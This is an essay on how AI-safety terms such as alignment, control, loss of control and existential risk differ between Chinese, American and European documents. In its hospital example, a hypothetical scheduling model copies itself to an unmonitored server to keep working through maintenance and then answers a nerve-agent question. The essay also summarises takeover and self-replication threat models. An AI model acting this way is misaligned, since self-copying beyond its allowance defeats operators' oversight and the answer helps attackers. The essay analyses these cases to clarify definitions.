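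Newcomers can infer very little from the Japanese borrowing, so it doesn't mislead them much. The Korean word is more likely to mislead, since a programmer who hears *jeongnyeol* will probably think first of sorting algorithms. In Russian, *soglasovanie* suggests two parties coming to terms, where either might give way, whereas *vyravnivanie* sounds more like correcting something uneven.

"Aligned" also has a political connotation in some languages. English speakers call the countries that stayed out of both Cold War blocs "non-aligned", and French (*non-alignés*) and Spanish (*no alineados*) use their own forms of the word. In these three languages, "aligned" can therefore suggest taking somebody's side, which makes it natural to ask whose. The Chinese name for these countries, 不结盟 (roughly "not forming alliances"), is unrelated to the Chinese term for AI alignment, and the same is true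 of the Japanese, Korean, Russian and Arabic names.

None of this shows that the technical terms apply to different things. A Japanese engineer and a Korean one can read the same English papers and agree about which models are aligned, even if they first associated the words with different things. Connotations probably matter more for officials and newspaper readers, who see the word without a definition.

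Explanations avoid this problem but can add meaning that the original term doesn't have. The *BSL AI Glossary*, from British Sign Language Glossaries of Curriculum Terms, defines AI alignment in sign. The English translation describes a process of keeping a system's behaviour consistent with "human goals, values, and safety requirements". A student would find this much clearer than *araimento*, but it makes safety part of alignment, which Khlaaf objects to.

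### *Duiqi*, *jiazhi duiqi* and the words for misalignment

Chinese researchers use *duiqi* much as English-speaking researchers use "alignment". Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Theories, Techniques, and Evaluation of AI Alignment*, a Chinese-language survey from Peking University, define 人工智能对齐 ("AI *duiqi*") as making the behaviour of AI systems consistent with human intentions and values. They add that alignment concerns a system's intentions and goals more than its capabilities. Their definition resembles English ones because they draw heavily on English-language research.

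Ji and colleagues use *jiazhi duiqi* (价值对齐, "value alignment") more narrowly than *duiqi*. In the broad sense, *duiqi* requires an AI system to fit both morally neutral preferences, such as a user's wish to have a task done, and moral and ethical considerations. *Jiazhi duiqi* covers only the second. Writing the landlord's letter as he wants it would be *duiqi* in the broad sense, and sparing the tenant would be *jiazhi duiqi*. They also discuss deliberate misuse, such as criminals using AI to design a biological weapon, outside alignment, in a separate section on AI *anquan*. So at least one Chinese survey separates alignment from safety more than the British glossary does, although Ji and colleagues remark that the boundary is becoming blurred.

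Chinese philosophers have criticised *jiazhi duiqi*. Sun and Wang, in *Reconstruction of the AI Governance Paradigm*, describe it as the dominant approach to governing AI ethics, which aims to keep AI consistent with 人类价值观 (human values). They fear that values could instead flow from AI to people, which they call reverse value alignment. AI systems could first deceive people about their values, then take over their decisions and finally "colonise" them. Xia, in *The Paradigm of Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, would replace alignment with 价值共生 ("value symbiosis"), based on mutual benefit and recognition.

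Großmann, writing in English, has much the same worry about a reversal. He argues that people who spend a lot of time with AI systems may change their values, so deploying a system alters the standard by which they will later judge it. The idea of a reversal therefore need not come from the image in *duiqi*, where two things line up and either could have moved.

Chinese terms for misalignment are less settled. Ji and colleagues use 未对齐 ("not yet aligned"), 不对齐 ("not aligned") and 对齐失败 ("alignment failure"), and treat the first and last as equivalent. Unlike "misaligned", "alignment failure" suggests that somebody tried to align the system. In *企业人工智能价值对齐*, a review of value alignment in companies, Wang, Zhang and Zhu (2026) call one risk 价值偏离 ("departure from values").

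*Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), a bilingual text on loss of control from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, uses yet another word. It quotes a Chinese white paper that gives 目标函数失配 as one cause of AI agents leaving their intended course. The English version translates this as "objective-function misalignment". The objective function is the quantity that a system is built to maximise, and 失配 means "mismatch", as when two parts of an electrical circuit don't suit each other.

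An English reader will probably connect this with the debate about machines that pursue their own goals. The Chinese phrase comes just before a failure of resource management and sounds more like an engineering fault. Both versions could still cover the same incidents, since an objective function that doesn't match what people want is a standard example of misalignment. But someone searching the Chinese text for 对齐 would miss the passage and find only 价值对齐 ("value alignment" in the English version), which appears later among the measures for preventing loss of control.

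### What comes after "aligned with"

"AI alignment" and its Chinese equivalent, 人工智能对齐, can both be used without stating what AI is aligned with. When writers do state it, they often choose "human values" (人类价值观), which is hardly more specific. *The goal of AI value alignment*, an article in a Chinese journal, gives a particular target in its subtitle, "Natural justice".

Experts in an unofficial dialogue between the two countries on AI and national security have written parallel glossaries that can be compared directly. Both sides' entries for "trustworthy AI" describe what a good system should conform to, though neither defines alignment. In the American glossary, published by Brookings (2024), people can trust AI systems "built to align with core values in society" in ways that minimise harm to individuals, groups and society at large. According to the entry, defining trustworthiness in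 a testable way is still "a work in progress".

The Chinese entry in Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) calls for a people-centred approach that increases human wellbeing, respects people's rights and interests and protects privacy. AI must be fair, explainable and "always under human control". A note on transparency adds that it must not harm national interests. The entry also includes the phrase "ensuring social security", which here means the security (*anquan*) of society rather than pensions. The sentence closely follows China's *Global AI Governance Initiative*, which uses the Chinese term 社会安全.

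The American side talks about society's core values and the Chinese side about rights and privacy, the reverse of what a reader might expect. In the English version of the Chinese glossary, the word "alignment" appears in the definition of reliability, where a system works "in alignment with its intended goals".

The American phrase leaves open which society is meant and who decides what its core values are. A Chinese official could accept it unchanged, because China has an official list of twelve "core socialist values", which include prosperity, democracy, freedom, equality, the rule of law and patriotism. If both governments promised to align AI with core values in society, their agreement might be merely verbal, in the sense Chalmers describes.

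Chinese law also makes these values compulsory, whereas in the landlord's case good values and the law were separate targets. The interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers and users of such services to uphold core socialist values. The same clause forbids content that incites the overthrow of the socialist system, damages the country's image or undermines national unity, along with terrorism, ethnic hatred and pornography. This list of banned content is a better guide to what a model may say than the twelve values are, since few people anywhere would object to the word "equality".

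### A different concept or a different target

One view is that Chinese regulators and Californian developers share a concept of alignment but give it different targets. If any person, group or document can supply the target, a government's list of values can serve as well as a company's. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, comes close to this view. He borrows a framework from economics in which a principal relies on an agent to act for them. The values of a human principal and an AI agent can differ when someone has specified the AI system's objectives wrongly, or when the two have different information. His account doesn't require the principal to be a user, a company or morally admirable.

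The techniques are just as flexible about what AI is aligned with. In a 2018 paper that Smart and colleagues quote, Jan Leike and colleagues call their approach "agnostic to the ethical paradigm" and to the legal or social framework, provided there is enough feedback. Smart and colleagues also review a model trained on Chinese laws and texts about morality, and treat it as value alignment like the rest. Großmann cites recent work arguing that alignment methods can enable censorship, which suggests that alignment need not have a good target. In Dungeons & Dragons, which Language Log suspects helped popularise the word, a character's alignment can be both lawful and evil.

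Some people, however, use "aligned" to mean "having good values". They would call a chatbot that won't recommend Uyghur cultural programmes misaligned, even if it follows the rules faithfully. A Chinese official who used the word the same way could call a model that encourages separatism misaligned. Both sides would mean the same thing by "aligned" but disagree about which values are good.

A better argument for a difference is that alignment, according to Ji and colleagues, is mainly about a system's intentions and goals, while the interim measures place a duty on people who provide or use a service. The measures never use the word *duiqi*. A company could largely satisfy the clause on content by adding a filter that blocks forbidden answers, without changing the model behind it. Someone worried about takeover would consider this compliance rather than alignment.

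This seems right but incomplete, because the same division exists within English. Jha and colleagues describe a common usage in which a language model is aligned if its observable behaviour is what its users or developers want. In that usage, a model trained to give only permitted answers is aligned with the regulator's wishes, and it isn't obvious why a filter should be so different. Researchers who care about a system's underlying goals would call neither one aligned, whether they wrote "alignment" or 对齐.

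So core socialist values seem to be a different target for alignment more than a different concept of it, at least if alignment covers behaviour as well as goals. As with *anquan*, the two sides could drop the word and still disagree about what a chatbot may say about Taiwan, so a better translation of "alignment" would not settle the disagreement.

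## Control, controllability and loss of control

A company that filters its chatbot's answers has some control over what users read, whether or not the underlying model is aligned. But the word "control" doesn't specify who has it, what they control, or how much is enough.

Suppose a hospital in Chengdu uses an American model to schedule operations. The doctors can overrule any booking, so in one sense they control it. But the developer can change or withdraw the model overnight, and Chinese officials may dislike depending on a foreign company even if the doctors check every booking. Others may worry mainly about dangerous information, since a model trained on texts about anaesthetics was probably also trained on texts about nerve agents. People who care only about the bookings can still disagree about whether a doctor should approve each one or just be able to switch the system off.

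English speakers use "control" both for operating a machine and for restricting something by law. Cruise control regulates a car's speed, export controls restrict where goods may go, and a controlled substance is one that most people may not own. Chinese speakers often use *kongzhi* (控制) for controlling a machine and *guanzhi* (管制) for legal restrictions, so English has the broader word in this case.

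### Two definitions of loss of control

The American glossary from Brookings and the Chinese one from Tsinghua CISS both have entries on control.

| Term | American glossary | Chinese glossary |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | People can't direct or oversee an AI system, for example because it is misaligned or can deceive people, improve itself or copy itself | An AI system doesn't operate according to the goals people intended, or people can't effectively oversee it and intervene |
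| Controllability | People can understand, regulate and manage a system's decisions and output | People use their judgment throughout development and use, can direct, supervise, suspend or stop the system, and remain responsible for it |
| Meaningful human control (of weapons) | People make informed decisions, know enough to act lawfully, and have a tested weapon and proper training | People confirm the weapon's choices at critical points |

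Li Qiang, a specialist in military law, wrote the Chinese entry on loss of control. He found no established definition of the term in Chinese writing about AI, so he started from the ordinary word *shikong* (失控), which joins "lose" and "control". Control means steering something and keeping it within limits, and *shikong* is the opposite. Li's definition has two parts. A system may stop working as rules or people require, or people may lose the ability to operate and manage it.

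The half of Li's definition about people's ability is close to the American definition, but the half about the system's behaviour has no equivalent there. If a warehouse robot keeps stacking boxes in the wrong aisle while its supervisor watches, ready to switch it off, this is already a loss of control under Li's definition. It probably isn't under the American one, since the supervisor can see what the robot is doing and stop it. The American experts mention misalignment as a possible cause of loss of control, whereas Li defines a system that departs from its intended goals as out of control.

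Everyday Chinese usage may explain some of this. The subject of *shikong* is usually the thing that is out of control, such as a car on an icy road. In English, the driver loses control and the car goes out of control, so someone who reads "loss of control" looks for the person who lost it.

The Chinese experts treat "human control" as another name for controllability and include the ability to stop the system, which the American experts put under a separate term, "governability". The American definition of controllability requires understanding, so a system that nobody understands but anyone can switch off would not meet it. The same system might meet the Chinese definition, which doesn't mention understanding but requires somebody to be responsible for what the system does.

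Li's remark about the missing definition applies to English much as it does to Chinese. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) describes a similar situation in English, although the term already appears in a California law and in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Some English definitions are about losing reliable direction or oversight, while others require that there is no clear way to regain control. Some cover failures that already happen, and others cover only very advanced future systems.

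Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, reviewed 130 works, extracted 12 concrete scenarios, and compared them by how severe the harm was and how hard it would be to stop. It then proposed three degrees of loss of control. A "deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience but falls below the economic threshold that the American government uses for national-level events. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control means human extinction. The warehouse robot would be a deviation at most, so an English speaker who adopted this scheme might agree with Li about the robot and disagree with other English speakers.

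### Weapons knowledge as a loss of control

Li's entry also includes an example that most English speakers would put in another category. He takes it from the second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, where the heading is 核生化导武器知识、能力失控. The English version translates this as "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities", and the item covers missiles as well as nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

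The worry is that models learn basic weapons theory from their training data and can look up more in outside documents while answering. Terrorists could use them to learn how to design, make and use such weapons, and the existing systems for keeping this knowledge from them would stop working. This could happen without any AI system disobeying anyone, because the model may answer a terrorist just as it would answer a chemistry student.

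English speakers usually call this misuse. Sheehan and Singer do so when they discuss this item, and they treat loss of human control over advanced systems separately. The official English text of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) also separates the two. It lists the weapons risk under "misuse of dual-use items and technologies" and "AI becoming uncontrollable in the future" under ethical risks. In the later version, the committee partly just renamed an existing worry, but an English reader who compared only the headings of the two versions could conclude that China had started to worry about a new kind of rogue AI.

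The second version does discuss rogue AI, in an item about a system that suddenly becomes far more intelligent, acquires resources, copies itself and competes with humanity for control. The heading of that item uses 脱离人类控制 ("breaking away from human control"), while the weapons item uses *shikong*. The official translators rendered these as "loss of human control" and "loss of control", so the two headings look much more alike in English than in Chinese. The Chinese heading of the rogue AI item also puts quotation marks around 自我意识 ("self-awareness"), which the English version leaves out.

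Chinese experts can distinguish the two risks. Sheehan and Singer quote a commentary on the framework by Hong Yanqing, a law professor, who gives AI-assisted weapons of mass destruction and AI that evolves uncontrollable behaviour as separate examples of existential risk.

The weapons item doesn't fit Li's definition very well either. His definition is about how an AI system operates, and a model that helps a terrorist may be operating as intended, with its makers still able to intervene. The item makes more sense if it refers to losing control of weapons knowledge. Governments have restricted this knowledge for decades, but they can hardly do so once it is inside a model that anyone can download. An English speaker who thinks of arms control will easily understand this meaning.

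The American glossary also extends the idea from AI systems to military crises, in which an AI weapon may work exactly as instructed. Its entry on an "out of control AI-powered military crisis" includes cases where a government uses an AI weapon but has little confidence that it can tell which of its own actions will escalate the conflict.

Negotiators could deal with the difference by listing cases. Both governments would presumably like to keep nerve agents away from terrorists. But if they promised only to "prevent loss of control", the Chinese side could think the promise covered this case and the American side could think it didn't.

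They would also need a consistent translation. In the English version of Li's entry, 失控风险 (the risk of *shikong*) becomes "uncontrolled risks" in one measure and "loss-of-control AI risks" in another. In English, an uncontrolled risk is one that nobody is managing, which is not what the Chinese means. A related phrase, 人工智能失控事件, becomes "incidents where AI loses control", which implies that the AI had been in control. Li was quoting the framework in all three places, so the official translators may be responsible for the wording. In China Daily, *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) reports Hong's warning about "runaway risks" that could threaten human survival, apparently another translation of 失控风险.

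### How much control is enough

Li suggests that two tests from international law could apply to AI by analogy. Courts use them to decide whether a state is responsible for the acts of an armed group, and the AI system would take the place of the group. A state has *overall control* of the group if it organises, coordinates or plans the group's military actions as well as funding or equipping it. *Effective control* requires proof that the state directly ordered the particular acts.

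The hospital in Chengdu would have overall control of its scheduling model if it set the priorities and planned how the model was used. It would have effective control of a particular booking only if somebody had ordered that booking. Hardly anyone could meet the second standard for a system that makes thousands of decisions an hour, because such a system is meant to work without anybody ordering each one. The analogy is also awkward because the tests exist to assign responsibility. A state accused of backing a militia would therefore rather fail them, while the operator of an AI system wants to be able to show that it has control.

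According to Sheehan and Singer, the framework's second version has people keep "the final decision-making authority" at critical stages, and suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. These give people different amounts of control, because a person with the final decision has to act before the system does, while a circuit breaker helps only once something has started to go wrong.

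The same question has a longer history in debates about weapons, where campaigners and scholars ask for "meaningful human control". The American glossary takes the term's three components from a primer by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre. The operators must make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They must know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to be sure that the action is lawful. Finally, the designers must have tested the weapon well enough, and the operators must have enough training, for control to be effective.

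The Chinese experts note that this "is not an official military term" but a concept from scholars' papers. They take it to mean that people confirm the weapon's next action at critical points, such as verifying the target, locking on to it and carrying out the strike. Tsinghua CISS's Chinese text differs slightly from its English version. It has 有目的的人类控制, closer to "purposeful human control", and specifies a *final* confirmation, while the English version omits "final".

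The remark about official terms also applies to the United States. The Pentagon's directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a different phrase that does not specify which levels are appropriate.

Neither reading is stricter than the other, because the Chinese experts care about when people step in and the American experts care about how much people know when they decide. An operator who approves forty targets in two minutes, knowing nothing about any of them, has confirmed each strike and might satisfy the Chinese reading, but he would fail the American one. A well-trained commander who sends a thoroughly tested drone to find a radar in an area where she knows the only radar belongs to the enemy has made an informed decision. She could plausibly satisfy all three American components, even though nobody confirms the target before the strike.

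China's government has also proposed a category of "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which the Chinese glossary quotes from a 2022 working paper. Such a weapon has at least five characteristics:

1. It carries enough force to kill.
2. No human intervenes or has control at any point in its mission.
3. Nobody can stop it once it has started.
4. It kills regardless of conditions, places and targets.
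5. It learns from its surroundings and extends its abilities beyond what people predicted.

The English version calls the third characteristic "irreversibility", but the Chinese term, 无法终止性, means that the weapon can't be terminated. The English word could puzzle a reader, since killing is irreversible whether a person or a weapon does it.

Read literally, China's definition covers only weapons with all five characteristics, so the "unacceptable" category is very small, and a manufacturer could take a weapon out of it by adding an off switch. Some weapons would fall into neither of China's categories, because an "acceptable" weapon must stay under human control at all times. The American glossary counts a weapon as autonomous if it can select and attack targets without further human input, even if an operator can override it. Many weapons that Americans call autonomous therefore couldn't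 be unacceptable in the Chinese sense.

### "Secure and controllable"

The Chinese word for "controllable", *kekong* (可控), has an older use in technology policy, where it concerns foreign suppliers more than whether people can control machines. In 2014, China's banking regulator told banks to buy more technology that was *anquan kekong* (安全可控), usually translated as "secure and controllable". Foreign companies feared that banks would have to replace their products with Chinese ones, and the regulator suspended the rules in 2015. Later that year, the National Security Law called for core network technology, critical infrastructure and important information systems to be *anquan kekong*.

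Rules from 2017 made this more specific by asking reviewers of network products to consider whether someone could illegally take over or interrupt a product, whether its supply chain was secure, and whether the supplier could collect users' data or exploit their dependence on it. Here, Chinese users and the Chinese state are the ones who need control over the product and its supply. A Chinese-made server could meet this standard even if its software crashed every week, while the hospital's scheduling model might never meet it, even if it followed every instruction, because its developer is in America.

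Chinese documents on AI also use the word *kekong* (可控, "controllable"), often in a list. China's *Global AI Governance Initiative*, as quoted by the research academy 中国信通院, calls for AI technology with more 安全性、可靠性、可控性、公平性 (*anquan*, reliability, controllability and fairness). When the second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework came out, an official wanted it to encourage a "safe, trustworthy, and controllable" environment for AI development, as translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. The English translation of the Chinese glossary renders *kekong* as "manageable" in one passage about autonomous weapons and "controllably" in another.

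The newer meaning clearly dominates in the second version of the framework, where *kekong* appears in the same sentence as threats to human survival and the aim of keeping AI always under human control. According to Jiang, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory said on the internet regulator's website that the main objective had moved from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control.

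The concern with suppliers remains, though. In the first version, TC260 told developers to consider the supply-chain security of the chips, software, tools and data sources they use. An official who wants a "controllable" environment for AI development could easily have both meanings in mind.

"Human control" can also mean different things depending on who has the control. Sheehan and Singer describe the Communist Party's fear that AI could escape "human—and therefore the party's—control". The "therefore" is their reading of Chinese politics, and the framework itself refers to humans (人类). If they are right, Chinese officials could sincerely promise human control and assume that it included their own, while an American developer could make the same promise and mean that its engineers can switch the model off.

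### Whether people want control or connection

These definitions come from experts and officials, and the public may want something else. In *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested an idea from cultural psychology. European Americans tend to see themselves as separate from their surroundings and acting on them, while Chinese people tend to see themselves as connected to and influenced by theirs. If people think of AI as part of their surroundings, European Americans should want more control over it and Chinese people more connection with it. Ge and colleagues expected African Americans, who are familiar with both outlooks, to fall in between.

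The analysis covered answers from 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 people in China. Each person read about one imagined AI system, such as one that manages a home, helps people learn or monitors endangered species. Participants then rated from 1 to 5 how important it was for people to have control over what the AI does, and how important it was to feel connected with it. They also chose one description of an ideal AI from each of nine pairs, such as having little autonomy or having autonomy.

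| | European Americans | African Americans | Chinese | Variation explained by group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of control (1–5) | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 | 5% |
| Importance of connection (1–5) | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 | 17% |
| Preference for an AI with more influence (1–2) | 1.24 | 1.36 | 1.68 | 33% |

The three groups differed only slightly over control. All rated it well above the middle of the scale, and a respondent's group is a very weak predictor of their answer. The groups differed much more about what AI should be like. About 76% of the Chinese respondents wanted AI to have autonomy, compared with 28% of the European Americans, and 82% wanted it to have feelings, compared with 24%.

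The samples weren't well matched. The Chinese respondents were nearly nine years younger on average than the European Americans, and 70% of them were men. The differences remained after Ge and colleagues adjusted for age, gender, income and familiarity with AI, but they measured control and connection with only one question each.

Language is another problem, because both American groups answered in English and the Chinese group answered in Chinese. On control, the two American groups didn't differ reliably, and the only clear gap was between the English and Chinese answers. A slightly harsher connotation of the Chinese word for "control" could produce some of that gap. The result on connection is harder to explain this way, because African Americans rated it clearly higher than European Americans did in the same language.

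The study also doesn't show that Chinese people worry less about loss of control in the glossaries' sense, because no participant read about an AI that evades its operators or helps a terrorist. Someone who wants a household assistant with feelings and initiative may also want to be able to turn it off.

### One weekend at the hospital

Suppose the hospital's scheduling model receives notice on a Friday night that its server will be down for maintenance. It copies itself to an unmonitored server to keep booking operations. On Saturday, someone with a stolen password asks the copy how to make a nerve agent, and it answers as it would answer a toxicologist. On Monday morning, the engineers find the copy and shut down both versions within ten minutes. No patient is harmed, and nobody makes the nerve agent.

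| Definition | Verdict |
|---|---|
| American glossary, loss of control | Probably yes, over the weekend, because nobody was overseeing the copy |
| Chinese glossary, the system's behaviour | Yes, from Friday night, because nobody intended the model to copy itself |
| Chinese glossary, people's oversight | Probably yes, over the weekend |
| The framework's item on weapons knowledge | Yes, because of the answer about the nerve agent |
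| Apollo Research's degrees | A deviation, because there was little harm and the engineers stopped it easily |
| "Secure and controllable" in the older sense | Probably not controllable even before Friday, because the hospital depended on a foreign developer |
| Meaningful human control | Doesn't apply, because the model isn't a weapon |

The two "probably yes" verdicts depend on whether people who don't know about a copy are *unable* to oversee it. The engineers could have shut the copy down at any time if they had looked.

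The American and Chinese experts would most likely agree about the copying, though perhaps for different reasons. They would disagree if the model had never copied itself and the thief had asked the original the same question while the hospital's monitoring was working normally. Under the American definition, this would be misuse of a system that was still under control, but under the framework it could be *shikong*.

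## Risk, catastrophic risk and existential risk

No one came to harm that weekend, but most people would say the hospital had run a serious risk. How serious the risk was depends on how likely a disaster was and how bad it would have been.

The English text of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm (*Article 3 Definitions*, 2024). A chatbot that gives the wrong train time once in ten conversations may therefore pose a smaller risk than one that recommends a lethal drug dose once in ten thousand.

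Standards bodies have long used almost the same wording for product safety. They also use a second definition, from the ISO 31000 standard, in which risk is the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, whether good or bad. If a bank's software wrongly turns down loans, the first definition draws attention to the harm to applicants and the second to the consequences for the bank, which could include a fine. A draft European standard on AI risk excludes "risk faced by organizations", according to iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*. So "risk" has at least two technical senses in English alone.

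### The AI Act's definition in three languages

Ukrow (2025) reprints the German text of the definition in *Rheinland-Pfälzische Kommentare zum Recht der Digitalisierung*, and the Council of the European Union has published the French text.

| English | German | French |
|---|---|---|
| risk | *Risiko* | *risque* |
| combination | *Kombination* | *combinaison* |
| probability of an occurrence | *Wahrscheinlichkeit des Auftretens* | *probabilité* |
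| harm | *Schaden* | *préjudice* |
| severity | *Schwere* | *sévérité* |

None of the three texts explains how to combine probability with severity. Suppose one system is certain to kill one person and another has a one-in-a-hundred chance of killing a hundred people. Multiplying probability by severity gives one expected death for both, but a regulator could reasonably think the second worse. The word "combination" allows that judgement in all three languages.

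The French word for harm is the most likely to cause trouble. French lawyers often separate *dommage*, the damage itself, from *préjudice*, the loss that somebody suffers as a result. If a delivery robot breaks a cyclist's arm, the broken arm is the *dommage*, and the pain and lost wages are the *préjudice*. Poisoning a lake that nobody owns or uses probably counts as harm under the French text, although a strict reader might question this. French law has recognised ecological *préjudice* since 2016, and the Act's preamble describes harm broadly, as material or immaterial, including physical, psychological, societal and economic harm.

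The English text uses "harm" where the French uses several words. In the definition of a serious incident, for example, the English refers to serious harm to a person's health and to property or the environment, while the French uses *atteinte* for health and *dommage* for property or the environment.

*Sévérité* is a smaller oddity. In everyday French it means strictness, such as a teacher's, and the usual word for how bad an injury is would be *gravité*, which the Act uses in its article on banned practices. The translators of the definition probably stayed close to the English, and it is hard to think of a case whose outcome would depend on the choice of word. Courts treat the language versions as equally valid, so a real difference in meaning would matter, but these three seem to cover the same cases.

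The phrase "high-risk" departs further from the definition than any of the translations do. Classifying a system as high-risk doesn't require estimating a probability. The Act lists kinds of use, such as hiring, and a system with a listed use counts as high-risk unless it poses no significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The exception doesn't apply to systems that profile people, so software that profiles job applicants is high-risk in every language, even if it rarely makes a mistake.

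### Everyday words in English and Chinese

English speakers outside law and engineering use "risk" more loosely. It can mean a hazard (icy steps), the harm itself (a fall) or the chance of harm (the risk of falling). In 1992 the linguists Charles Fillmore and Beryl Atkins found that the word's uses share two ideas, an uncertain future and a possible harm. Phrases like "take a risk" also imply that someone made a choice, usually in the hope of gaining something. The AI Act's definition doesn't mention gain, although the European Commission must consider a system's benefits when it adds a use to the high-risk list.

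Chinese speakers use three common words for danger and risk. *Weixian* (危险) means "danger" or "dangerous", and can describe a tiger or an icy staircase. *Fengxian* (风险) means a danger that may or may not come about, and is the usual translation of "risk". Like the English word, it can be used when people hope to gain something, as in 风险投资 (venture capital), literally "risk investment". *Yinhuan* (隐患), which joins "hidden" and "trouble", refers to something already wrong that could lead to an accident, such as a fire exit blocked with boxes.

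*Fengxian* comes in degrees, so it fits the European definition well. 贾, 张 and colleagues, whose division of language-model risks appeared earlier, also grade those risks as high, medium or low. They adapt DREAD, a scoring method from Microsoft. Its criteria roughly cover severity (how much damage an attack would do and how many people it would affect) and probability (how easily attackers could discover, carry out and repeat it).

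The World Internet Conference's report on AI governance, *为人类共同福祉构建全球人工智能安全与治理体系*, uses *fengxian* and *yinhuan* in the same sentence. It refers to the *fengxian* that arise within the technology, then gives examples of *yinhuan*, including algorithms that are hard to explain and models that hostile inputs can easily fool.

Translating both *yinhuan* and *fengxian* as "risk" loses a useful distinction. An inspector who clears a blocked fire exit eliminates a *yinhuan* but only reduces the *fengxian* of a fire. Chinese officials often promise to eliminate *yinhuan*, which would sound naive in English if translated as "eliminate risks". "Hazard" is usually a better translation of *yinhuan*, though it doesn't suggest that the problem is hidden.

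### What makes a risk existential

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life originating on Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development. The philosopher Toby Ord defines it more briefly as a risk that threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. The explainer *What are existential risks (x-risks)?* treats Ord's definition as a rephrasing of Bostrom's. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* (2023) is similar, and gives extinction as one example of a catastrophe that permanently curtails humanity's potential.

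The American glossary from Brookings defines these terms with numerical thresholds instead. It calls a risk existential if it would permanently harm 20% or more of humanity (more than 1.6 billion people), or immediately make at least half of the world's infrastructure or livable environment unusable. A catastrophic risk meets the same thresholds within one nation.

For both entries, the glossary cites Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith's history of American defence planning in the 1960s. Late in that decade, the planners judged that the Soviet Union would be unlikely to attack if the United States could retaliate by destroying about a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. The glossary's percentages look very much like these figures, applied to the whole world instead of one country. But the planners were estimating what losses a government would find unbearable,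 not whether humanity could recover.

Suppose an AI system shuts down most of the world's power stations, water pumps and telephone networks in January. Tens of thousands of people die in hospitals and cold homes, but engineers restore nearly everything by the end of March. This is an existential event under the American glossary, because more than half of global infrastructure became unusable at once and the glossary's definition covers temporary losses. It isn't one for Bostrom, Ord and the Future of Life Institute, because humanity keeps almost all of its potential.

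Now suppose that a century later an AI system that nobody can switch off runs every government. It keeps people healthy, fed and entertained, but quietly prevents them from doing new science, leaving the Earth or changing the laws. Nobody is worse off than their parents, and life goes on like this until the Sun makes the planet uninhabitable. Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe. The American glossary's definition probably doesn't cover this case, since the infrastructure and environment are fine. It would apply only if people are permanently harmed by missing a better future that none of them has known, and it is unclear whether "harm" includes that.

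Other English definitions exclude both cases. In a RAND report prompted by a 2022 American law, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) use "existential" only for human extinction. They would presumably call the blackout a global catastrophic risk, their term for something that could significantly harm or set back civilisation worldwide. A textbook from the French AI safety centre CeSIA also includes the death of a large part of humanity if the survivors lack the means to rebuild society to current standards. A war that killed nine people in ten and left the rest farming by hand forever would therefore be existential under CeSIA's definition but not under RAND's.

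Bostrom's wording also differs from the Future of Life Institute's. If AI systems replaced humans and built a flourishing civilisation, intelligent life originating on Earth would arguably have survived, so the outcome might not count as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's wording. The institute would probably still count it as one, since its example of an existential catastrophe is human extinction.

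The meaning of "catastrophic" is no more settled. Under the American glossary, an event that permanently harmed 2,000 of Tuvalu's roughly 10,000 people would be catastrophic. An event that killed 60 million people in India would not be, unless it also ruined half of the country's infrastructure or livable environment, because the threshold for India is about 290 million people. RAND's global catastrophic category concerns civilisation as a whole, so it would almost certainly include the event in India and exclude the one in Tuvalu.

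*Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), from the American security think tank CNAS, describes a "divisive and often confusing debate" about how to define and distinguish severe AI hazards. That debate was largely in English. European law adds another term, "systemic risk", which *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) interprets as a large-scale threat that can affect entire societies or economies. It reviewed 86 papers and identified 13 categories of systemic risk, with threats ranging from structural discrimination to loss of control. Discrimination could therefore count as a systemic risk in Europe but fall far short of the American threshold for a catastrophic risk.

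### Chinese terms for the worst outcomes

American and Chinese experts discussed risk terms in Munich in February 2025. They exchanged 20 terms, and each side defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). The American entries on catastrophic and existential risk followed in March.

Chinese official language describes the worst outcomes without a number. The second version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, quoted in the second part of Tsinghua CISS's glossary, calls for strictly preventing loss-of-control risks that threaten humanity's "survival and development" (人类生存发展). Like Bostrom's definition, this phrase covers both extinction and a lost future, and an official could apply it to the blackout, the stagnant world, or both. But *fazhan* (发展, "development") in official Chinese usually means economic and social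 progress, and the phrase doesn't require the loss to be permanent, so an official who uses it may not be thinking of the millions of years Bostrom has in mind.

Researchers use a more direct equivalent, 生存风险, which literally means "survival risk". For *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) searched for Chinese statements containing this term, which they translate as "existential risk". Someone who sees the Chinese term without a definition will probably think of extinction rather than a world where everyone survives in comfort. 存在风险 is a more literal translation, but in ordinary Chinese it means "there are risks".

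*人工智能风险研究* (王, 2020) calls the future dangers of human-level AI 重大风险, or "major risks". Chinese officials use the same term for financial crises, so it doesn't by itself suggest the end of humanity.

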